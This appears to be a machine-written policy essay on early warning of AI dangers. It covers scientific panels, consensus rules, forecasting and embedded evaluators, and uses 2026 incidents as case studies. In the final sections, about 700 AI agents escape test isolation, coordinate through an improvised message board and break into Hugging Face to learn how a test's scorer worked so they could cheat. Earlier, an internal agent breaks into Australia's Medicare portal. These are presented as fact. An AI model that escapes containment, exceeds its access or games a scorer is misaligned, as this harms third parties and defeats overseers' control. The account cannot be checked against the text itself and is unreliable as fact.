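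In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for figures on the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it had been asked to research medical spending. Before the break-in, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency.

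That was early on 19 June in Australia and still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". They emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these dates from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

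The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency's experts confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported on 24 September that the government had made the breach public.

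OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the incident and another 29 to tell the agency. The company said that it wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The same wish for a complete account slows down scientific panels. In this case, even a two-sentence email in August would have been more useful than waiting.

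OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor. This apparent lack of serious harm is the main reason the American laws might not have helped. Even if the breach had counted as a reportable incident, California's 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen in late August, and the report would have gone to an emergency office in California. Australia would have heard about it only if someone in California or Washington chose to pass it on.

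The delay was even longer for an observatory. The OECD monitor depends on news, so it could hardly have recorded the breach before late September, some 14 weeks after it happened. A chart of incidents by publication date would therefore show the breach in September instead of June. Australia's own delays also weaken the case for blaming only the company. A country that wants early warnings needs a channel for receiving them and staff on duty to read them.

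### Measurement by national AI institutes

Some governments test AI models themselves, so they don't have to wait for an incident. The UK AI Security Institute is the best known of the institutes that do this. On 1 December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing attacks. They did so without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

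The conditions favoured the models. They ran without their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. So the result doesn't mean that a criminal could now do the same to a well-defended company. But the models are improving quickly. In April, a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time, and less than eight months later two models beat the hardest one.

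The institute's result comes closer to a warning than most of what the panels publish, because it concerns a particular harm, comes from people who ran the tests themselves, and is recent enough for a company or a bank to act on. The institute also said that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the cyber risk of both models. A scientific panel could cite the result within days, though it would have to rely on the institute's description of the tests.

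Other institutes share some of this work through an international network that launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have run joint tests, partly to find out why two institutes can get different results from the same model. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

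The network is a good place to develop common methods, but it has no power to demand a model from a company. Its founding members also did not include China, whose developers make the strongest models that anyone can download. The British institute generally gets early access to models because companies agree to give it, and a company worried about what the testers would find could, in principle, stop doing so.

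### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face breach were disclosed, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

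METR's six staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks.

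Three weeks later, METR published its first big findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the increase. This matters for warnings because if AI keeps speeding up AI research, all the other lead times will get shorter.

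Outsiders can't check much of this. For that assessment, Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Disclosing the redactions this way is much more honest than making them silently, but readers still can't check the conclusions against the removed evidence.

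On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) showed what private access can add. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR a private version of its report and extensive unpublished data, which someone writing the Safety Report from the public version alone would not have had.

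OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The groups are working on different questions under different terms.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is embarrassing. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms and argues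 that the programme is welcome but falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Transluce agreed to spend six weeks, unpaid and starting in early December, examining OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. It can read the models' unedited reasoning, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full results.

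That restriction is a serious obstacle to warning outsiders. An internal-only model drove most of the Hugging Face breach, and an internal agent broke into the Medicare portal. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model in December, it could tell the board committee but not the Australian government or the UN Panel.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors couldn't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's work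 and that Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

A harsher criticism applies to both companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner. Gyges wrote this in September, before METR contradicted Anthropic on the early warning threshold. That episode is some evidence of independence, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement. Evaluators whose access depends on a company's goodwill have a reason to avoid displeasing it.

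### Should an international body have the same access?

The two scientific panels can currently read only what these evaluators make public. A body with its own access to the companies could compare them, which an evaluator inside a single company can't do. It could also warn several governments of a danger at once. Australia learned about its own breach from an email to a public inbox, and most countries have fewer contacts in the AI industry than Australia.

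In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a single exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. So competitors will sometimes trust the same outsider with sensitive information. But all four chose to take part, and they already knew METR, a small American nonprofit. A UN body would find it much harder to win their trust.

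Anthropic raised the commercial objection in a dispute with the British parliament. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked the company for METR's full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

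The company is partly protecting its profits, but if the material really would help rivals build powerful AI faster, publishing it could make the problem worse. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and he asked for a private copy by 11 December. His argument seems right, at least for a body that can keep material confidential.

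It is less clear whether an international body can keep company information secret. The UN Panel's members mostly have other jobs, some of them at technology companies and one at a Russian state-owned bank. No sensible company would show all of them how it trains its models, and the American government, which voted against appointing them, would probably try to stop any company that wanted to. Giving more people access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, also creates more ways to steal them, and a thief could then run the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

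A small, security-vetted permanent staff would reduce that risk, but governments would then argue over who did the vetting. A body holding secrets it couldn't publish would also have to ask the other governments to trust it. That would be awkward for a scientific panel, whose authority depends on people being able to see its evidence.

It is more realistic to share conclusions without most of the evidence. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed much of the support for them. An evaluator could likewise be required to tell an international body, within days, that a company had probably crossed one of its own warning thresholds, without explaining how the company's models work. Governments would still have to trust an evaluator picked by the company, but they would hear about concerns sooner than they did with Anthropic's July models, on which METR published its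 doubts in November.

Incident reports are easier to share than model access because the victim's government usually needs to know only what happened to its systems. Developers could send the reports to the affected country and an international body at the same time as they send them to California or New York. A voluntary agreement might work for a while, but the Medicare case suggests that companies will wait until they have a polished account unless a law sets a deadline. California could begin by allowing foreign governments to receive its reports, though the federal government would probably object to a state conducting its own AI diplomacy.

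## What the search for agreement does to a warning

Even a panel with full access to the companies would have to agree on what it had found. Suppose 40 experts read the same report of an AI agent breaking into a government website. Some think a much worse break-in is probably coming, while others expect the company to fix the problem by next week. How they turn those opinions into one text affects how strong it is and how soon governments get it.

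### Turning many opinions into one text

The most cautious method is to publish only what every member accepts. If one member puts the chance of a disaster at 2% and the other 39 put it at 30% or more, all of them can sign a sentence saying the chance is at least 2% or that nobody can rule a disaster out. Both sentences are true, but a minister who reads them won't learn that almost the whole panel is worried.

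A panel can also vote. The Oxford plan for the UN Panel, by Morse and colleagues, would have let two-thirds of the expert committee approve a working group's report but required consensus on the yearly report. The plan's rule of including every credible position would have made consensus easier, since an expert can presumably accept a paragraph that describes a rival view more readily than one that adopts it.

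Calibrated language helps a panel reach agreement because members only have to settle on a range of probabilities. An expert who puts a risk at 67% and another who puts it at 89% can both accept "likely". The reader can't tell which of them is closer to the panel's view, though that may not matter much for a decision.

A range can also leave out the most severe outcomes. In its 2013 report, the IPCC gave "likely" ranges for sea-level rise, which run from roughly the 17th to the 83rd percentile. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) points out that such a range gives no information about the highest 17% of outcomes. Engineers planning a coastal nuclear power plant care mostly about those outcomes.

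The last method, which the Safety Report uses, is to let the chair decide and let the others record their dissent. The timing of a warning then depends largely on how much evidence it takes to persuade the chair.

### A worked example

Suppose a panel is considering whether an AI danger is real, and each month's evidence doubles the odds that it is. The median member starts at odds of 1:16, which is one chance in 17, or about 6%. The member whose assent would bring agreement to 90% starts at 1:256, or about 0.4%.

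If members agree about how strong the evidence is, it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. The median member goes from 1:16 to 1:8 after one month, then to 1:4, 1:2 and finally 1:1. In general:

months needed = log₂(odds required ÷ starting odds)

| Claim | Odds required | A majority accepts it after | 90% accept it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More likely than not" | 1:1 | 4 months | 8 months |
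| "At least one in ten" | 1:9 | 1 month | 5 months |

(Strictly, the deciding member is at exactly even odds after four or eight months, and needs a little more evidence to say "more likely than not". The figures for "at least one in ten" round up to whole months.)

Requiring 90% agreement instead of a majority delays a warning by four months, whichever claim the panel is considering. The sceptical member starts with odds 16 times lower, and those odds must double four times to make up the difference. Choosing the weaker claim saves three months under either rule. A panel that requires only a majority for "at least one in ten" can therefore publish seven months earlier than one that requires 90% agreement on "more likely than not".

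The slower panel also understates what most of its members think. By the time 90% of them accept "more likely than not", the median member puts the odds at 16:1, a probability of 94%. When 90% accept "at least one in ten", the median member already puts the probability of danger at 67%. Nobody in this example is timid or dishonest, so the understatement comes entirely from waiting for the sceptics.

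A two-thirds vote falls in between. If members' starting odds follow a bell curve on a scale of doublings, two-thirds of them would accept "more likely than not" after a little over five months. That is fairly close to the time a majority needs, which suggests that most of the delay comes from persuading the last third of the panel.

Real panels could be slower than this, because experts often disagree about how much the evidence proves. If the sceptical member thought each month's evidence was worth only half a doubling, he would need 16 months to reach even odds. Panels could also be faster. If a single dramatic incident raised everyone's odds by a factor of 256, both members would reach at least even odds on the same day. Agreement is easiest when the evidence is overwhelming, and for many dangers that probably means after the harm has begun.

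In principle, the same rule also delays reassurance, since a panel that wants to call a danger very unlikely has to persuade its most worried members. In practice, delaying reassurance matters less than delaying a warning, because when a panel publishes nothing, most governments carry on much as they would if it had told them not to worry.

### How likely a danger has to be

The choice between "more likely than not" and "at least one in ten" should depend on what a government or company would do with the warning. A simple rule is to act when

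p × L > C

where p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss that acting would avoid, and C is the cost of acting. Dividing both sides by L gives p > C/L. If the avoidable loss is ten times the cost, the threshold is one in ten.

Suppose that delaying a model's release would cost $100 million and prevent $1 billion of damage if the danger is real. If the probability of danger is 10%, the delay prevents $100 million of damage on average, which equals its cost, so the delay is worthwhile at any higher probability. A panel that waits for "more likely than not" acts as if the damage prevented would be only twice the cost of preventing it, which seems far too low for most of the dangers that people want AI panels to warn about.

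The lower threshold produces many false alarms. If a panel issues 100 warnings at exactly 10%, harm should follow about ten of them. In the example, companies would spend $10 billion on delays and avoid $10 billion of damage, so the warnings would break even, but the press would have about 90 false alarms to report. The chance that the first seven warnings are all false is 48%. A panel could do its job perfectly and still go years without a visible success, and governments may decide the UN Panel's future as early as 2027.

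Warnings issued at higher probabilities are false less often. At 30%, for example, about seven in ten are false.

A late warning has to be more certain to justify the same response, because L includes only the loss that can still be avoided. If a company has already released the model and recalling it would avoid only half the damage, the threshold rises to 20%.

The panel should not choose the threshold alone either. A bank that can install a software patch cheaply might act at a probability of 1%, while a parliament considering a law that is hard to repeal might want 50%. A panel that is not allowed to recommend policy is badly placed to weigh those considerations, but it could publish the probability and let each institution apply its own threshold.

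The rule works less well for extreme risks. If the possible loss is 10,000 times the cost of the precaution, the threshold is 0.01%, and nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.01% from one of 0.001%. Applied literally, the rule would justify expensive precautions against almost any imaginable disaster.

### Has the climate panel understated risks?

The IPCC has the longest record of any panel of this kind, so researchers can compare its projections with what happened. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement had drawn attention to expected outcomes, and that policymakers also needed to hear about the more extreme possibilities that consensus might exclude or downplay.

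Their main example was the IPCC's 2007 projection that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. The previous report had given a range of 9 to 88 cm. Between the two reports, scientists had seen parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than their models predicted, which gave them good reason to be less certain. Yet the published range narrowed and its upper end fell, mainly because it left out the possibility of ice flowing into the ocean faster. According to the extracts in Grist, the 2007 summary's discussion of the centuries after 2100 didn't mention the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres.

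Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, reconstructed the decision partly from interviews. The IPCC scientists decided to assume that ice flow would stay roughly constant, and did not try to forecast changes in it. They could have used the existing ice models with caveats, published several rough estimates, or presented their figures as a probable lower bound. Several of them told the interviewers that their choice was the best judgement possible at the time. *A closer look at the IPCC report*, a letter published in January 2008, accused Oppenheimer and his co-authors of making misleading statements about the episode.

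The IPCC's defenders are right that it stated the omission and that some of the research on rough estimates had not yet passed peer review. But 59 cm is easier to remember than a caveat about ice flow. This was a poor way to handle a possible disaster, even if each step was defensible.

Oppenheimer and his co-authors also gave the example of ozone, where assessors missed a harm completely. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss using chemical reactions between gases. Most discounted reactions on the surfaces of particles, although some worried about them. Assessments generally played down this uncertainty until researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The neglected reactions turned out to explain the hole.

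Brysse and colleagues think such cases have a common cause, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a calm one. Hansen (2007), a climate scientist, gave an example from the 1970s. When John Mercer suggested that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called this alarmist as more authoritative, although it wasn't obvious who was right.

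Some of the evidence for this bias is direct. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's report. Brysse and colleagues also note that the IPCC predicted in its 2001 report that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. And no IPCC projection at the time included the greenhouse gases that melting permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

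The IPCC hasn't always understated the risks. Temperature and sea level both rose more slowly than its first report had projected, and its judgements about hurricanes were close to those of a separate group of experts. The critics also aren't fully independent of each other, since Michael Oppenheimer worked on both the 2007 article and the 2013 paper.

The climate blog RealClimate (2019) found the least-drama thesis unconvincing and argued that the examples instead showed scientists preferring quantitative to qualitative reasoning. That explanation fits the sea-level case at least as well, since the scientists left out the one process they couldn't model reliably. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Timid experts might speak more freely in an anonymous survey, but experts who leave out whatever they can't calculate need permission to publish rough estimates.

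Garner and colleagues compared 74 studies of sea-level rise and found that most upper estimates for high emissions exceeded the IPCC's. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a likely range of 52 to 98 cm for the highest-emissions scenario, while upper estimates published since run as high as 2.5 metres. Garner and colleagues suggest that consensus among many authors may be one reason the IPCC's estimates are lower, but also point to its choice of models, its narrower percentiles and the absence of coastal planners from the process. Any of these upper estimates could also be too high, and nobody will know which ones were until much later in the century.

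The best evidence in the IPCC's favour comes from checking its old projections. In 2025, Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf compared the sea-level projections in the IPCC's 1996 report with 30 years of satellite measurements. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC had projected a rise of almost 8 cm, and the sea rose by 9 cm. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* also found good agreement over 96% of the ocean's area.

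The 1996 projection came so close partly by luck. It underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by roughly 1 cm. Ice has remained a weak part of the projections. From 2007 to 2017, the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets added 12.3 mm to sea level. Landrigan, Imdieke and Pearson report in *Ice Sheet Loss from Greenland and Antarctica Track Worst-case IPCC AR5 Projections* that this matched the IPCC's most pessimistic projections.

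So the IPCC seems to have been good at estimating the most likely outcome and worse at conveying what might happen if a poorly understood process went badly. That weakness is fairly minor in an assessment but serious in a warning system, because warnings are often about poorly understood processes.

An AI panel could easily make the same mistake. It has plenty of figures for how well AI systems do on tests, but no good model of how people might lose control of one, so a panel that trusted only numbers would say little about that danger. The AI panels seem to have mostly avoided this. The UN Panel devoted its first brief to loss of control, and the only adviser who recorded a dissent in the Safety Report's interim version thought its tone was too negative. Bengio's influence in both panels may partly explain this.

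### What agreement protects

The simplest argument for consensus is that it removes individual mistakes. Suppose each of 40 experts has a 20% chance, independently of the others, of seeing a danger that isn't there. The chance that a majority will make the same mistake is then less than one in 100,000.

But this is mainly an argument for deciding by majority. Suppose the danger is real and each of the 40 experts has a 60% chance of recognising it. A majority would recognise it 87% of the time, but 36 or more would do so only about three times in 100,000. Real experts talk to each other, which should help them agree, but they also read the same papers, so they can all be wrong together. The figures therefore overstate both how reliable a majority is and how hard it is to get 36 experts to agree. Still, a panel can filter out most false alarms without giving a small minority a veto.

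Broad agreement also makes a finding harder to dismiss. If 21 members of a panel issue a warning and 19 object, a company's lobbyists will quote the 19. Governments that would rather do nothing can pick the experts who agree with them, as they already do without a panel. A warning from 36 of 40 members leaves both with fewer dissenters to quote. When the response needs several rival governments to act together, it could be worth waiting a few weeks for broader agreement.

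The strongest argument for consensus is probably that it protects credibility. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned in a press release that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. They had good evidence, having measured very high levels of chlorine monoxide, a chemical that signals ozone destruction. But the late winter was warmer than expected, the cloud particles needed for the reactions didn't form, and no hole appeared.

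In the backlash that Brysse and colleagues describe, the Washington Times accused people at NASA of wanting to cause panic because of their environmental ideology, and a scientist at another government agency compared the affair to Chicken Little. A NASA spokesman then said that the agency wouldn't put out another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". In the winter of 2010–11, an ozone hole did open over the Arctic, comparable to those over Antarctica in some years.

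NASA's original warning was reasonable, but its new policy was unreasonable because the story of a danger is usually complete only after the harm has happened. Still, the episode shows how much a false alarm can damage even a respected agency that had the chemistry right. A new UN panel with no track record, facing an unfriendly American government, would have much less credibility to lose.

The worked example gives a rough idea of how well consensus protects against false warnings. If the median member's probabilities are right, a panel that waits for 90% agreement on "more likely than not" will be wrong in about one warning out of 17. A panel that warns as soon as a majority accepts "at least one in ten" will be wrong in about eight out of nine. The first panel would have an excellent reputation but publish seven months later. That delay might matter little if the harm takes two years to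 arrive, but if it takes six months, the warning would come too late.

Brysse and colleagues ask what scientists are preserving their credibility for, if not to alert people to real hazards. A panel needs a reputation before anyone will listen to it, but that reputation doesn't help it warn people if it never takes the risk of being wrong. False alarms would do less damage if the panel had given a probability each time, because people could check whether harm followed about one in ten of its 10% warnings. NASA's statement that a hole "could" develop can't be checked this way because it gives no probability.

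### Publishing the disagreement

A panel could ask each member for a probability and publish the full spread, a method called expert elicitation. In the worked example, the panel could do this on the first day, reporting a median of 6%, with a tenth of the members at 0.4% or lower. Three months later, the median would be 33% and the sceptical member's figure would be 3%. Governments could see the estimates rise without waiting for the members to agree on wording.

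Elicitation has also brought out opinions that the IPCC's text did not. Garner and colleagues cite a survey in which most experts expected sea level to rise by more than the likely range in the IPCC's 2013 report. But an expert's estimate isn't necessarily a good one. Someone who knows a lot about ice or neural networks may never have tested whether events they call 10% likely happen 10% of the time. Officials can also pick whichever end of the spread suits them, but they can do the same with newspaper interviews, and a published spread at least lets them see how unusual their preferred expert's view is.

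Minority statements are better for explaining why somebody disagrees. Morse and colleagues compared them to the reservations that countries attach to treaties, which let the rest of the text go ahead. Morse and colleagues would also have let the industry and civil society councils add footnotes, but only if all of a council's members agreed, which would probably have made them rare.

A footnote in a finished report does little to speed up a warning, though. For that, a minority would need the right to publish before the majority was ready. But with the bell curve in the worked example, a quarter of the members put the danger above 20% before any new evidence arrives. If a quarter of the panel could issue a warning once they put the danger at one in ten, they would do so immediately, and probably do the same for a long list of other dangers. A minority warning would have to show clearly how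 many members supported it.

The IPCC now uses another method for the ice sheets. Its sixth assessment includes a dashed curve, separate from the likely ranges, for ice-sheet processes that are unlikely but would have large effects. The scientists had low confidence in the projections, so they only had to agree that they couldn't rule the outcome out, not on how probable it was.

This is a clear improvement on 2007, and an AI panel could do something similar for loss of control or an engineered pandemic. Such scenarios are useful to people who design things that must not fail. Garner and colleagues report that when decision-makers took part in making projections, they always considered the high-end estimates useful. But if a scenario has no probability attached, a government can't use it to decide when to act. "Cannot be ruled out" also covers a huge number of possible disasters, so a panel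 could publish 50 of them without effectively warning anyone.

Oppenheimer and his co-authors suggested instead that smaller groups quickly write short special reports, perhaps in competing teams. A team of six would have fewer people to persuade than a panel of 40, and if two teams separately reached the same alarming conclusion, that would be better evidence than agreement within one team. If they disagreed, governments would see it at once. AI panels could try this cheaply, provided the teams didn't all rely on the same company's tests.

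### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments go furthest in dropping the search for agreement. Each participant gives a probability for a question with a clear answer and a deadline, and the organisers score everyone once the answer is known. They can combine the forecasts by taking a median or average, so nobody has to draft or negotiate a joint statement. Participants can also change their forecasts as soon as news arrives.

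In 2026, AI systems became roughly as good at forecasting as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question over the summer, a gap that could easily be chance. They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

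The Metaculus Cup, open to both people and machines, shows the same trend. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and an AI system came third. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville wrote that a bot was leading the summer cup on 20 August. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. AI systems took the top two places when the summer cup ended in September, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

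The comparison with superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, is less certain. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on its test. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that AI systems had not matched its forecasters in its work for clients. It also cited the professionals' large leads on Metaculus, but the summer results have weakened that argument considerably.

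The most useful result for a scientific panel may be Wilson's finding that a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals, far worse than the team of the ten best. Adding forecasters doesn't help much if most of them are mediocre. A panel chosen for its breadth, as the UN Panel was, might therefore do better to weight its members by their forecasting records than to count them equally, although I doubt that its 40 members would like being tested.

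Tournaments are weakest on the questions that matter most for a warning. Typical Metaculus questions in the spring were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by March. Good Judgment points out that such short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude. A high score also doesn't prove skill by itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise, so organisers can only rank forecasters against each other. Nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, and organisers can't ask about a danger that no one has thought of.

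A panel could still use tournaments for the steps that might lead to a catastrophe. It could ask whether an AI agent will break into another government's systems within six months, or whether a model will beat a particular defended test network by June. The answers would come soon enough to show which forecasters deserve attention. Bots could update hundreds of such forecasts every day at little cost. But some of the best bots come from xAI and Google DeepMind, which also build the models in question, so it would be sensible to keep some human forecasters on the same questions.

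## The Hugging Face breach as a test of speed

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best available test of how quickly a panel can respond to an event, because OpenAI and the UN Panel have published enough dates to reconstruct the timeline. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had left off some of the usual safeguards to do so. It intended to keep the AI agents isolated from the internet and from one another. But without a human directing the individual steps, many of them got online, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find a way to cheat on the hacking test.

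Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

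### From the first message to the UN brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI dates the agents' activity only to "between May and July 2026", on the web page for its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a more exact timeline, which starts on 12 May, when an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI's accompanying technical report also records that an agent tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May. Counting from that attempt would add four days to the delay.

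By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent use the improvised message board and get internet access it shouldn't have had. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated traced the activity to the hacking test. The on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped.

A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI's security team repaired the service and blocked the weaknesses it had found, but the leaders of the response didn't realise what the messages between agents meant. The tests resumed on 7 July. Four days later, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

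Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff investigated further and connected the two events only after another internal alert on 19 July. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July and published a fuller account on 26 August. The UN Panel's brief followed on 21 September.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
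| First message until OpenAI staff notice unauthorised activity | 12 May to about 26 May | 14 |
| Until the first security alert | To 27 June | 32 |
| Until the alert that leads OpenAI to stop the tests | To 19 July | 22 |
| Until OpenAI's public disclosure | To 21 July | 2 |
| Until OpenAI's fuller account | To 26 August | 36 |
| Until the UN Panel's brief | To 21 September | 26 |
| **Total** | | **132** |

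The first four stages took 70 days and the last two took 62, so more than half of the delay came before the public knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. For 56 of those 70 days, somebody at OpenAI had already seen part of the problem.

OpenAI is the only source for the dates in May and most of June. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July. Their terms excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI has an interest in how these events are presented, but its timeline includes the decision of 27 June, which a company inventing a flattering account would be unlikely to include.

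### Where the time went

The Panel accounted for at most 26 days of the delay, or about a fifth. If it had published on the same day as OpenAI's fuller account, governments would still have waited 106 days from the first message. Drafting and reaching agreement may not have taken all 26 days. The Panel released the brief as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly, so it may have held a finished text for a week or two to get a better audience.

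The largest avoidable loss was probably inside OpenAI. Hindsight makes this easy to overstate, because a stray note in May looks much more ominous after a break-in than it would have among the records of many other test runs. But the staff who responded on 27 June knew that agents were using an internal service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. Stopping the test would have set the research back somewhat, but it would have given OpenAI two weeks to work out what was happening before any agent ran commands at Hugging Face.

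OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ slightly on the company's responsibility. The blog post says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says only that they "could have". The blog post's wording seems right.

Better monitoring would have helped too. OpenAI already had a system that reads models' written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though this may be optimistic because the estimate was made in hindsight. Still, a day's warning is enough time for a company to stop its own experiment, but not for a parliament to act.

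The 36 days after disclosure are harder to judge. People in the AI industry were already demanding details on 24 July, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and OpenAI promised a report without saying when. By 29 July, Fortune (2026) had a 23-page report from Hugging Face. A panel could have used that report to write a short brief 54 days before the actual brief appeared.

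A July brief would have contained at least one significant mistake. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had been given impossible tasks and had already worked out the answer by cheating. They kept going because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI found that the extra effort did not improve their scores.

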